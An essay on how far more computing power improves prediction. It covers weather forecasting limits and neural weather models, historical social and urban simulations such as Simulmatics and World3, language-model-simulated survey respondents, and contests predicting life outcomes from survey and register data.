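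Suppose that halving the smallest scale forecasters can measure and simulate lets them forecast four days further ahead. The next halving adds two days, the one after that adds one, and so on, so the total gain is always less than eight days. If each halving takes 16 times the computation, the fifth adds only a quarter of a day and brings the computation needed to about a million times the original amount. In more recent simulations, the limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast is about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

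Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a neural network trained on past weather. They made a forecast, compared it with what happened, and calculated how to adjust the starting data to reduce the error. They repeated this many times for each of 732 starting times in 2020. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. A subset of 61 forecasts, which they adjusted over a longer period, kept some skill for about 33 days.

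No forecaster could use this method, because it requires knowing the future weather. Vonich and Hakim present it as proof that such starting data exist, and leave open whether anyone could find them in time. When they put the adjusted data into a different neural network, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21%, so much of the adjustment seems to have compensated for GraphCast's mistakes. GraphCast's grid was also too coarse to include the small scales where Lorenz's fast-growing errors begin.

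In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of learned weather model and found that the standard ones lack the butterfly effect. Tiny errors in them grow at a steady rate, without the rapid early growth seen in physical models. Long forecasts from such a model are therefore weak evidence that the real atmosphere is predictable for a month.

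### Models that learn the weather

By 2026, learned models were more accurate than the best physical models on many common measures and used several orders of magnitude less computation. Leading forecasting centres had begun to use them. A learned model takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later, then uses that prediction as input for the next step.

The networks learn from about 40 years of "reanalysis", a reconstruction of past weather in which a physical model fills the gaps between observations. People had to work out the physics before there was anything suitable to learn from, so the networks' success is weaker evidence than it first appears for Sutton's view that learning from data beats building in human knowledge. The new models also use far less computing power for each forecast, so the improvement didn't come from using more of it per forecast.

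Neural networks can forecast from 40 years of past weather alone, an approach that had long seemed hopeless. By one estimate, finding a close match for today's weather would take 10^30 years of records. Neural networks need far less data because they don't depend on a close match and can apply what they learn from weather in one region to similar weather in another.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues think another reason is that the training data leave out small, fast processes. They tested this on a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on all the variables at the finest time step predicted the slow ones about seven times less accurately than a network that saw only the slow ones at longer intervals. The first network had learned how quickly small errors grow, while the second had learned only the average effect of the fast variables.

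The researchers found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. The version that steps 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one-hour version gave them for only 2.0 days. However, the one-hour version reuses its own output 24 times as often, so some of the loss may be accumulated error.

Leaving out detail has drawbacks. One of the networks could "predict" the weather 6.5 days into the past, although physical equations break down rapidly when run backwards. This suggests that the networks have learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere. They also predict extremes poorly when their training data contains nothing similar, so a forecaster who relied on them alone could miss the storms that matter most.

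### Why weather suits computation

Weather forecasting meets four conditions that make extra computing power useful:

- **Known equations.** Physicists knew most of the relevant laws before anyone had a computer. Even the learned models depend on these laws through their training data.
- **Dense measurement.** Thompson and colleagues count more than 10,000 surface stations, 7,000 ships, 3,000 specially equipped aircraft and some 230 satellites.
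- **Daily feedback.** Forecasters can score a three-day forecast after three days, and they make new ones every day. They soon learn whether a change to the model helped.
- **No reaction to the forecast.** It rains or stays dry whatever the forecaster announces, whereas in society a widely believed forecast that a bank will fail can make its customers withdraw their money and bring the failure about.

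## What happened when social scientists built large computer models?

Social scientists began using computers around the same time as meteorologists but had few of their advantages. They had no reliable equations for how people behave, their data were patchy, and they sometimes had to wait decades to find out whether a forecast was right. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) describes how quickly researchers started simulating people anyway, at a time when most of their readers had never seen a computer. As late as 1966, one publication introduced the computer by comparing it to a clerk who is no better than his instructions.

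Social scientists' large computer models often helped people work out what a theory implied, but their forecasts of whole cities or economies were mostly disappointing. Faster computers fixed fewer of the models' problems than the builders had hoped.

### A simulated electorate

In 1952 the television network CBS used a Univac computer to predict the presidential election, and it correctly forecast an Eisenhower victory. *The People Machine* (Spicer, 2020) describes how the forecast caught the attention of a group of mostly social scientists and mathematicians, who formed the Simulmatics Corporation under its founder, Ed Greenfield. They hoped to predict all sorts of behaviour, from buying corn flakes to urban unrest.

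For the 1960 election, a team led by MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool collected election returns and opinion surveys going back to 1952. According to an article on the history website Bunk, the team sorted voters into 480 types and issues into 52 clusters. One type was white Catholic women on lower incomes who lived in big eastern cities and supported the Democrats. The resulting table had 480 × 52 = 24,960 cells, each showing how one type of voter felt about one cluster of issues.

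John F. Kennedy was a Catholic, so the team simulated an election in which religion was the main issue. They wrote a rule for each broad group. Protestant Republicans would vote as they had in 1956, some Catholic Republicans would switch to Kennedy, and he would lose the Protestant Democrats who objected to a Catholic president. For example, if 80% of a voter type normally voted Democratic and a fifth of those voters objected, Kennedy would get 64% of that type. The computer estimated each state's result by averaging the types, weighting each by its share of the state's population. *Election Simulation* (1965) notes that the rule for Protestant Republicans gave Nixon some advantage, because Eisenhower had won in a landslide in 1956.

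Pool and his co-authors reported the results in their 1964 book *Candidates, Issues, and Strategies*. Across 32 northern states, the correlation between Kennedy's simulated and actual share of the vote was about 0.82, even though all the survey data were from 1958 or earlier. The simulation therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the variation between states (0.82² ≈ 0.67). That is a good result, but the correlation only measures how well the simulation predicted differences between states. It would have been just as high if the simulation had overestimated Kennedy's share by ten points in every state. The team also chose religion as the issue from their own understanding of the campaign, without using the computer.

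A modern phone could do the simulation's arithmetic in a fraction of a second. The simulation worked because it drew on a large archive of surveys and a simple theory about an issue that mattered that year.

Later projects went worse. The historian Jill Lepore's *If Then* (2020) describes Simulmatics's botched attempt to analyse the 1962 election results for the New York Times. The company then relied largely on defence contracts in Latin America and Vietnam, where its work included searching local media for keywords that might warn of a revolution. American voters have fairly stable party loyalties, which pollsters had measured for years, and regular elections show whether a forecast was right. Simulmatics had nothing comparable for countries at war. Spicer thinks its conclusions were probably not much use for changing behaviour at the time. The company closed in 1971.

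### Cities in a wind tunnel

City planners of the 1960s wanted to test policies before adopting them. In *Models and Techniques for Urban Planning*, the planning researcher Douglass Lee compared this to testing a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel. America was building motorways on a huge scale, and planners knew that traffic depends on where people live and work, so they needed to forecast both.

Ira Lowry's 1964 model of Pittsburgh was one of the most influential. *The Revival of Urban Modeling* (Benenson, 2012) explains that it divided the city into households, "basic" employers whose customers were mostly elsewhere, and retailers who served local people. The planner specified where the basic jobs were, and the program worked out the rest. Suppose a city has 100,000 basic jobs, each job supports 2.5 residents, and every five residents support one retail job. The first 250,000 residents need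 50,000 retail workers, who bring another 125,000 residents, who need another 25,000 retail workers, and so on. The city ends up with 200,000 jobs and 500,000 people.

The program also assigns them all a place to live by analogy with gravity, so that nearby districts attract more of a workplace's employees than distant ones. If attraction falls with the square of distance, and two equally pleasant districts lie 5 and 10 kilometres from a factory, four-fifths of the workers who choose between them will live in the nearer one.

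In Greensboro, North Carolina, another team divided the land into 300-metre squares and estimated how likely each was to be developed. They ran the model repeatedly from the city as it was in 1948 and compared the median run with the real city in 1960, which was a better test than many later models received.

Batty (2001), in *Models in planning*, lists many problems with the models of this period. Teams got bogged down collecting data, computation was expensive, and some teams never finished. The models didn't address policymakers' questions, and often only their developers could understand them. But he thinks the main problem was that researchers didn't know how cities work. They assumed that a city is always at or near equilibrium, so they could fit a model to the present city and use it to calculate a future one in a single step. This left out how cities change, so such models were little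 help in understanding the decline of an inner-city neighbourhood or who would gain and lose from redeveloping it.

### Lee's requiem

Lee attacked the whole enterprise in a 1973 article, "Requiem for Large-Scale Models". He compared the models to dinosaurs, which collapsed rather than evolved, and drew three conclusions:

1. The models had achieved none of their goals, and there was little reason to expect them to do better in future.
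2. For every purpose a model was supposed to serve, there was either a cheaper way to get better information or a more useful question to ask.
3. Long-range planning would have to change drastically if planners wanted to have any influence on the long run.

He also named seven sins of large-scale models. Benenson's summary includes these six:

- Hypercomprehensiveness: the modellers tried to explain too much at once.
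- Grossness: they relied on data about large groups and areas.
- Mechanicalness: they had to force everything into the narrow language of computation.
- Expensiveness: data and estimates of the parameters cost a great deal.
- Hungriness: the models needed enormous amounts of data.
- Complicatedness: the modellers couldn't properly understand what they had built.

Lee called the seventh problem "wrongheadedness", meaning that a model's equations didn't do what its builders claimed. Benenson's list instead has "tuningness", which means adjusting a model until its output looks reasonable. The two problems are related because a model with a hundred adjustable parameters can match today's city even if its theory is wrong. The match then gives people false confidence in the model's forecasts.

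San Francisco spent $500,000 on a model of its housing market, then largely abandoned it because it was too expensive to use. Orchard-Hays, in *On Complaints About Applying Models Effectively*, mentions surveys in which American government agencies were dissatisfied because they couldn't make proper use of the large models they had paid for.

Lee expected bigger computers mainly to let modellers make bigger mistakes. Human Transit's *quote of the week* (2013) reproduces a passage in which he rejects the idea that programming a computer makes people think more rigorously. He thought people easily got lost in trivial details, so that "the effort of making the computer understand" replaced thinking about the problem.

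Edward Feigenbaum, one of the founders of AI, had argued the opposite in 1963. He wrote that a simulation won't run if anything is missing, so its author has to think about every part, whereas a verbal theory can skip over a mechanism that nobody understands. Both men had a point. A programmer has to fill every gap with something, but the program will run even if that something is a bad guess.

### The modellers reply

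Some modellers accepted part of Lee's criticism and became less ambitious. *Large-Scale Urban Modeling* (1979) defended models that cover a single sector of a city. Lee had recommended simple models that start from a particular policy problem.

Other researchers kept building comprehensive models. Miller (2018), in *Integrated urban modeling*, cites a review's count of about 200 model systems developed over 40 years, 20 to 40 of which were still in active use. He argues that this proves such models are practical, contrary to Lee's view, and that they now have much better foundations in the economics of housing and individual choice.

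But Miller also describes the field as "in the doldrums". Some cities had adopted models and others had abandoned them, so there had been little net growth. Most models in use had designs more than 20 years old. They were still bad at predicting what developers would build and where, which limits their other predictions, because people can only move into buildings that exist. Miller also considers it a chronic weakness that many modellers can check their models only against the data used to fit them.

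This is fairly close to a test of what computing power can do on its own. If computing power for a given price doubled every two years, it grew about six-million-fold between Lee's article and Miller's. By 2001, Batty thought the problem of computation was nearly solved, while problems of data and theory remained. The test is imperfect because Miller blames part of the stagnation on small budgets, divided planning departments and a lack of young researchers, though faster computers don't fix those problems either.

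Faster machines let modellers simulate individual households instead of whole districts. Miller (2018), in *The case for microsimulation frameworks for integrated urban models*, considers how far this can reduce Lee's sins. Elsewhere, he argues that rules for individuals are easier to explain to officials than equations for districts. But Batty reported that models of individual choice had matched real behaviour less well than the coarser models. Extra detail helps only if the modeller knows how individuals make decisions.

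Traffic models did better. In Duisburg, Germany, researchers combined a simulation with data from check points on the roads to reproduce the city's traffic in real time. Benenson concludes that urban models work when they deal with physical objects whose behavior researchers understand and for which data are available. Drivers stay on the road and try to avoid hitting the car in front, and researchers can soon check predictions against sensor data. Traffic therefore shares many of the features that make weather suitable for forecasting by computer.

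### World3 and the limits to growth

In the late 1950s Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, developed system dynamics, a way of simulating systems whose parts affect each other with delays. The user specifies stocks, such as people or factories, and equations for how quickly each one grows or shrinks depending on the others. Forrester first applied the method to industry. His 1969 model of a city suggested that building a lot of low-income housing could make urban decline worse. He then built a model of the world.

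His colleagues Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and others developed this into World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972). World3 connected population, industry, food, non-renewable resources and pollution, and simulated the years 1900 to 2100. In the standard run, growing industry uses up the best resources. Extracting the rest takes more and more capital, until too little capital is left to replace worn-out factories. Industrial output collapses in the 21st century, followed by food production and population. With twice the resources, growth lasts longer and pollution causes the collapse instead.

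The book illustrates the danger of exponential growth with a formula. If a resource would last s years at today's rate of use, but use grows at a rate r, it will last only

T = ln(rs + 1) / r years.

The answers depend mainly on r:

| Reserves at today's rate of use | Use grows 3% a year | Use grows 1% a year | Use stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 46 years | 69 years | 100 years |
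| 500 years | 92 years | 179 years | 500 years |

At 3% growth, finding five times as much of the resource only doubles the time until it runs out. Critics objected to the assumption that resource use grows about as fast as the economy. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and people look for new deposits, recycle, or use something else. The middle column applies if the economy grows at 3% but needs 2% less of the material per unit of output each year, and the last column applies if efficiency keeps up with growth.

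In *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), the economist William Nordhaus complained that Forrester hadn't drawn a single relationship in his earlier world model from actual data. *Models of Doom* (1973), by researchers at the University of Sussex, found that steady technological progress could postpone or prevent the collapse. Defenders answered that progress has to continue indefinitely and arrive in time, which nobody can guarantee.

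Later comparisons with data have been more favorable to World3 than its early critics were. Graham Turner of CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, found in 2008 that the previous 30 years had followed the standard run fairly closely. In 2021 the sustainability analyst Gaya Herrington extended the comparison by about two decades. She found the best match with two other scenarios, one with twice the resources and one with very rapid technological progress. Only the first ends in collapse, but the two hardly differ before about 2020, so the data can't yet show which is right. Population and industry were also already growing in 1972, so anyone who simply extended those trends would have got a good deal right.

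A laptop can now run World3 in well under a second. Researchers can therefore try thousands of combinations of assumptions and see which ones matter, but they can't learn from these runs how quickly technology will improve.

The Meadows team said they were using World3 to explore the system's general tendencies, not to make exact predictions. The model succeeded on those terms, at least politically. Holme and Tsvetkova trace today's degrowth movement and the UN's sustainable development goals partly back to it.

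### Economic models and the Lucas critique

Macroeconomists had far more data than Forrester. By around 1970 their largest models had hundreds of equations for things like consumption, investment and wages, with parameters estimated from decades of national statistics. To find out whether all this detail improved the forecasts, they needed a simple benchmark, a deliberately plain model to compare them with. The simplest kind predicts each variable from its own recent past:

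y(t) = a + b × y(t − 1) + error.

This equation does not represent consumers or companies. In 1972 Charles Nelson compared slightly more elaborate benchmarks of this type with a large model that economists had built for the Federal Reserve. The benchmarks did better overall outside the period used to fit the parameters. Professional forecasters often adjusted the large models' output by hand, which tended to improve the forecasts, so some of the credit belongs to the forecasters' judgement.

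In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), Robert Lucas identified a deeper problem. The parameters of these models described how people had behaved under past policies. If the government changed its policy, people would change their behaviour, and the old parameters would no longer apply.

Suppose unemployment, in per cent, is

u = 6 − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation).

For years everyone expects inflation of about 2%. An economist who looks at the data from this period will find that u = 7 − ½ × inflation, which suggests that the government can cut unemployment to 4% by raising inflation to 6%. Unemployment does fall at first. But once people expect 6% inflation and build it into their wage demands, the bracket is zero and unemployment returns to 6%, while inflation stays at 6%.

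The economist's equation was wrong because it did not distinguish between inflation and expected inflation. More data from the calm years would only have made the estimate of that equation more precise, and a faster computer would only have calculated the wrong policy sooner. Lucas accepted that the models could still forecast well in the short run if policy stayed much the same. But he objected to using them to choose between policies, which was a large part of why governments wanted them.

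Economists responded by building models in which households and companies form expectations and plan ahead. These are better suited to policy questions, but they haven't solved forecasting. In 2010 Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak found that a leading model of this type forecast American growth and inflation poorly. Simple benchmarks and the Federal Reserve's own staff did about as badly, perhaps because the economy was so stable in those years that most of the changes in growth and inflation were noise.

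### What simulation was good for

The models were still useful despite their poor forecasts. A planner who has to write down how new roads affect house prices may discover that nobody in the department agrees on the effect. People learned from system dynamics that a sensible policy can backfire through a chain of delayed effects. A model can also expose gaps in modellers' understanding. Benenson describes a trend towards keeping the rules as simple as possible and checking how robust the results are when planning policies vary. If they aren't robust, he thinks, the modeller most probably doesn't understand the system.

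People sometimes learned the most from the simplest models. In 1969 Thomas Schelling showed how a city can become segregated even if nobody wants much segregation. In one version of his model, people of two groups live on a grid and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Each move changes the neighbourhoods that people leave and enter, which can make others move too, so quite mild preferences can produce almost complete separation. Schelling discovered this without a computer, and the explanation is easy to follow without one. Segregation alone is therefore poor evidence of how prejudiced people are, though the model doesn't show how much of any real city's segregation arose this way.

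### Populations built from language models

Before language models, simulated people could only follow rules that a programmer had written. When Kathleen Carley and Allen Newell listed what an artificial person would need in a social simulation, they admitted that they had managed everything except the ability to understand other people and organisations. Language models are trained on vast amounts of text in which people discuss each other, so they can at least imitate this ability without rules written for it.

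To simulate a survey, a researcher gives a language model a description of a person, such as a 58-year-old Catholic nurse in Ohio who votes Republican, and asks how that person would answer a question. The researcher repeats this for thousands of descriptions chosen to match the population. Pool's team used a similar method in 1960, but with 480 types instead of individual descriptions and hand-written rules instead of a language model.

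The most impressive results for individuals come from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. On a standard social survey, the model's answers matched the real person's about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only 81% of the time, so the model was about 85% as accurate at predicting their answers as they were at repeating them. Simulations based only on age, sex, race and political views reached about 71% on the same measure, so much of the improvement came from the interviews, which add measurement rather than computing power.

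In another 2024 study, Luke Hewitt and colleagues tested group averages, using GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments with about 105,000 participants in total. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, and it was just as high for unpublished experiments, which the model can't have memorised. But the model tended to overestimate the size of the effects.

Later work was less encouraging about predicting individuals. In 2025, Tianyi Peng and colleagues built "digital twins" of survey participants from their answers to hundreds of earlier questions. Across 19 new studies, the average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was only about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than people's, and adding the personal detail did little to improve predictions of the average answer.

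Both results can be right because they measure different things. If 80% of people answer yes to a question, a program that always answers yes will be right 80% of the time without using any information about how people differ. Correlation measures only how well a program predicts those differences. Errors about individuals can also cancel out in an average, so a model may predict an experiment's average result well while predicting individual participants' answers poorly.

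Unfortunately, errors that all the simulated people share don't cancel out. If b is the shared error, s the spread of individual answers and n the number of simulated people, the typical error of the average is

√(b² + s²/n).

Suppose a yes/no question has a spread of 50 percentage points and a shared error of 5. The typical error is about 5.2 points with 1,000 simulated people and 5.0 with a million, so a thousand times more computation reduces the error by only a fifth of a percentage point.

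Language models commonly share errors when they simulate people who have to think strategically. Yuan Gao and colleagues (2025) had models play a game in which each of two players asks for between 11 and 20 dollars and receives it. A player who asks for exactly one dollar less than the other also gets a 20-dollar bonus. Most people ask for a few dollars less than 20 because they expect the other player to undercut them too. Most of the models asked for close to 20, and nearly all the methods the researchers tried failed to reproduce the human pattern.

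Companies already sell this kind of simulation. Park co-founded one of them, Simile. Another, Aaru, simulates voters and customers. The accounting firm EY reported that Aaru's simulated investors reproduced most of the results of one of EY's large surveys within a day, which is encouraging, though EY is also Aaru's business partner. In 2024 Aaru simulated the American presidential election and wrongly predicted a narrow victory for Kamala Harris. Many human forecasters were also wrong, and a single close election is weak evidence of how accurate its simulations are.

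### Which of Lee's faults has computation cured?

More computation has helped most with the faults that came from slow machines:

| Lee's fault | Has more computation cured it? |
|---|---|
| Expensiveness | Mostly for the calculations, but data and skilled staff still cost a lot |
| Grossness | Largely, since models can now represent individuals |
| Mechanicalness | Partly; language models accept ordinary descriptions of people |
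| Hungriness | Partly; data are easier to collect and process, but detailed models need more |
| Hypercomprehensiveness | No; it has become easier to include too much |
| Complicatedness | No; models have become harder to understand |
| Wrongheadedness | No |

Respondents simulated by a language model cost very little to question, and a customer no longer has to collect much data first. But anyone could read the rules that Pool's team wrote for Protestant Democrats and object to one of them, which nobody can do with a language model's billions of parameters. Researchers can also tune the results more easily, by rewording the questions and the descriptions of respondents until the answers look plausible.

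Lucas's objection also applies to language models. A model has learned from what people wrote under past policies, so its answers about a new tax may reflect how people talked about old ones. A company can check its simulated population against existing surveys, but customers want to know about products and policies that nobody has tried.

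## How far can lives and societies be predicted at all?

Peng's digital twins used hundreds of each person's earlier answers but were poor at predicting how that person would differ from everyone else. A better language model might improve the predictions, but only if the earlier answers contain enough information about the later ones. Sociologists have had the same problem predicting real lives. They have used thousands of facts about each family, the records of entire countries and the latest machine-learning methods, but their predictions are often only a little better than a very simple model's.

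### Two kinds of error

Suppose a researcher wants to predict teenagers' test scores from records of their childhood. Some children will have identical records but different scores. Since a model can't tell these children apart, the best it can do is predict their average score. The spread of scores among children who look identical in the data is the irreducible error. A model may also get the averages wrong, perhaps because it has learned from too few children. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, call this learning error. The two add up to the total:

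E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(E(Y | X) − f(X))²].

Here Y is the score, X is the child's record, and f(X) is the prediction. The left side is the average squared error, and the two terms on the right are the irreducible error and the learning error.

More computing power, better algorithms and data on more children can reduce only the learning error. Researchers can reduce the irreducible error only by measuring something new or predicting a different outcome. But new measurements can increase the learning error, because the model then has more to learn from the same number of children.

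Researchers usually report accuracy as R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always predicting the average).

Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, and predictions no better than guessing the average give 0. Say the test scores have a variance of 100, so a child's score is typically about 10 points from the average. If 80% of that variance comes from things that leave no trace in the records, even a perfect model with unlimited computing power will have an average squared error of 80. Its R² can't exceed 1 − 80/100 = 0.2, and its typical error is √80, or about 8.9 points instead of 10. If imperfect learning adds 10 to a weaker model's average squared error, its R² will be 0.1. Extra computing power might raise that to as much as 0.2.

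### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test of how predictable lives are is a 2017 competition, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used data from a study of families, many with unmarried parents, who had a child in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They had also tested the children's vocabulary, visited their homes and questioned their teachers.

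Contestants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years until the child was 9. For half the families, they also got six outcomes from when the child was 15: the child's school grades, the child's grit (perseverance), eviction, material hardship, the main caregiver losing a job, and the main caregiver taking part in job training. They had to predict these outcomes for the other families, which the organisers kept secret.

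None of the 160 teams that made valid submissions predicted any outcome well. The best R² was about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. For comparison, the organisers used a simple model with four variables that an expert chose: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age 9. The best submissions were only somewhat better than this model, and many were worse.

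The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. Even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best one was to the truth, and combining submissions hardly helped. The same families were hard for everyone to predict, typically those with unusually high or low grades or those that suffered an eviction. This suggests that much of the error was irreducible. But the teams had only 2,121 families to learn from, so they may also have shared a good deal of learning error.

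Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, tested what far more computation could achieve with the same study. They predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 and trained up to 15,160 models for each, which would have taken a single machine about 40 days. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the selected model was no better than predicting the average. For outcomes that were also in the Challenge, their scores were similar to the winning teams'.

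They also compared each selected model with a regression on a single variable, which a program picked automatically. The median gain in R² was 0.01. Complex models did much better for a few outcomes, but that advantage could be misleading. For height at 15, the selected model reached an R² of 0.62 and the one-variable model only 0.33. When the researchers gave the simple model a second variable, the child's height percentile at age 9, it also reached 0.62. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites similar results from other social data, where models with a single variable, or with only neighbourhood or district information, competed with more complex ones.

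Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and have so far analyzed data from only half of the families. Newer models trained on many other tables of data might do better, but nobody has yet tested them on all these outcomes. To do much better, they would need to find many patterns that millions of models have missed.

### Why the predictions failed

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the data lacked. They chose many whose children's grades had been much better or worse than the winning model predicted. The families' stories, given here with pseudonyms, suggest several kinds of missing information.

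Some of what affected the children's later school performance had not yet happened when they were nine. Bella had a happy early childhood, but then her father died, and by 15 she was fighting at school and struggling in class. Charles attended an online school and usually did well when he worked in the dining room, where his parents could watch him. In the term for which the study happened to collect grades, he was working in the basement, where he often played video games. He reported a grade average of 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the predicted average was 3.15.

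The survey missed other facts. Lola's average was 3.75, above the predicted 3.04. An elderly neighbour looked after her before school, and her grandparents gave her an address that got her into a better school. Hennessey's average was 1.25, below the predicted 2.71. At age nine, she had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. In the interview, she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house.

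People can usually find a reason for something once it has happened, so these interviews can't show how much each kind of missing information matters. But they make it less likely that the survey left out one or two decisive questions. Lundberg and colleagues didn't find a small set of extra variables that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions, and what mattered in one child's life was often irrelevant in another's.

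This also makes the learning problem harder. If an expert cut the 12,942 variables down to 1,000 and allowed any two of them to interact, a model would have to estimate 1,000 separate effects and 499,500 interactions from about 2,000 families. A faster computer can fit such a model easily, but the added speed doesn't show which of the 500,500 effects are real.

### Records of whole populations

Government registers cover far more people. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) used Danish records for about six million people from 2008 to 2015. They treated each life as a text in which every event, such as a diagnosis, a new job or a move, is a short sentence. They trained a transformer called life2vec on these texts, much as developers train language models.

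Life2vec predicted which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the following four years, scoring 0.41 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was 11% better than the alternatives, which included actuarial tables and other neural networks. Because the coefficient is a correlation, its square, about 0.17, is roughly comparable to R². By this measure, life2vec was no more accurate than the best predictions of school grades, though death and grades are very different outcomes. Savcisens and colleagues, however, present their result as very different from the Challenge's.

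Most of what life2vec achieved seems to come from the data. Larger versions of the recurrent networks it was compared with did no better than smaller ones. A recurrent network could also predict some answers to personality questions from the same records, though less well than life2vec. Savcisens and colleagues credit much of life2vec's versatility to the dataset. Life2vec did better for people with more health events on record, while the total number of events made little difference.

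A later Dutch competition separated the contributions of data and models more clearly. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023 (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict*). Some teams had training data on about four million people from population registers, while others had data on 987 people from a survey.

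The organisers scored the entries by F1, which combines the share of actual parents that a model finds with the share of its picks that are right. The best register model found 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of those it picked did have one, which gives an F1 of 0.59. The main results were:

| Data and model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Registers, a few basic demographic facts | 0.19 |
| Registers, best model trained on a sample as small as the survey's | 0.50 |
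| Registers, life2vec or a language model, adapted to the task | 0.57 |
| Registers, best model (decision trees) | 0.59 |
| Survey, people's stated intention to have children | 0.64 |
| Survey, best model (decision trees) | 0.76 |

The more elaborate models, life2vec and the language model, did slightly worse than decision trees, a much older method. The teams worked in 2024, so a current language model might do better. Using data on thousands of times more people raised the score from 0.50 to 0.59, and most of that gain came from the first 100,000 people. But a single survey question about whether and when people wanted children gave a score of 0.64 by itself.

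The survey and register scores aren't strictly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample. Sivak and colleagues corrected for this in two ways, which lowered the best survey score to 0.68 and 0.63, still above the registers' 0.59. When they tested both models on the same people, the survey model again made smaller errors. The division of error would lead us to expect this. Adding people to the data reduces learning error, which was already small with 100,000 people. Asking people about their intentions reduces the irreducible error, and more computation on tax and housing records could not fully replace that information.

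### How much is chance?

Some of the remaining error would persist even if researchers knew everyone's intentions. A couple who start trying for a baby at the beginning of a three-year period must conceive within about 27 months for the birth to fall within that period. If their chance of conceiving is 5% a month, they have a 25% chance (0.95^27) of not conceiving in time, so two couples who are the same in every measurable way may have different outcomes.

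Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which only age, partnership, intentions and chance determined who had a child. Chance affected how fertile people were, when they conceived, whether the pregnancy succeeded and whether contraception failed. For a population like the survey's, a model that had all the relevant facts about these people reached an F1 of 0.86 if all unplanned births (17% of all births) came from random contraceptive failure, and 0.94 if only 1% of births did.

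The best real model scored 0.76, so luck in conception and pregnancy explains only part of its error. The rest may come from missing data, imperfect methods, or luck in other areas of life, such as meeting a partner or losing a job. Better medical data might raise the ceiling by explaining some of the differences in fertility that the simulation treats as random, while couples who change their minds would lower it by making births harder to predict.

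### Predictable totals and unpredictable cascades

Totals for a whole society can be predictable even when individual lives are not. In the 1830s the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quételet noticed that the numbers of crimes and suicides hardly changed from year to year. If each of 100 million people independently has a 1-in-10,000 chance of committing a certain crime in a year, the expected total is 10,000, and the actual total will typically differ from that by only about 100. A forecaster who knows the rate can therefore predict the total to within about 1% without knowing who will commit the crime.

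This works because the people in the example act independently. When people copy each other, chance events can grow instead of cancelling out. Suppose everyone who shares a post online prompts an average of m other people to share it, with m below 1 so that the chain eventually ends. If the number each person prompts follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for independent chance events, the total number of shares has

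mean = 1/(1 − m) and variance = m/(1 − m)³.

Let m be the average number of further shares that each share of a post triggers. With m = 0.5, the average post gets 2 shares, including the first, with a standard deviation of 2. With m = 0.9, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 30. On a website with equal numbers of both kinds of post, a forecaster who knew the exact m of every post would still have an R² of only about 0.03, because luck in the first few steps has such a large effect on the total. If 100 people separately shared each post at the start, the lucky and unlucky chains would largely cancel out, and the same knowledge would give an R² of about 0.78.

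Travis Martin, Duncan Watts and colleagues studied this problem on Twitter in a 2016 paper, *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*. Their best models used extensive data on users, their past success and the content of their posts, but explained less than half of the variation in how far posts spread. The researchers then simulated the spread of posts on an artificial network similar to Twitter's, where they could give the forecaster perfect knowledge. Much better predictions were possible in theory, but only if all posts were about equally appealing and the forecaster knew exactly how appealing they were. Small differences in appeal, or small errors in judging it, lowered the limit considerably. They concluded that the realistic limit was probably not far above what their models had achieved.

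Forecasters can predict the size of a cascade much better once it is under way, because by the time a post has many sharers, the data already reflect some of the luck that affects its spread. In *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (2026), models that had seen the first three hours of a cascade predicted its size almost perfectly four hours ahead, but their accuracy fell steeply as the horizon lengthened to 24 hours.

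### Laplace's demon and social physics

Many people hope that enough data and computation will eventually overcome such limits. In *Machine Demons*, the sociologist Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra (2026) traces this hope to a thought experiment by the French scientist Pierre-Simon Laplace. Laplace imagined a being, now known as Laplace's demon, that knows the position of every particle and all the forces acting on it. With enough calculating power, it could work out the whole future, including when a flower will bloom and how many votes a candidate will get.

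Nobody thinks a real computer could do this. Quantum physics rules out the necessary measurements, at least on standard interpretations, and tiny errors grow in chaotic systems. But Pardo-Guerra finds a milder version of the idea in social science, where researchers often treat a failed prediction as a sign that they need more data or a better model.
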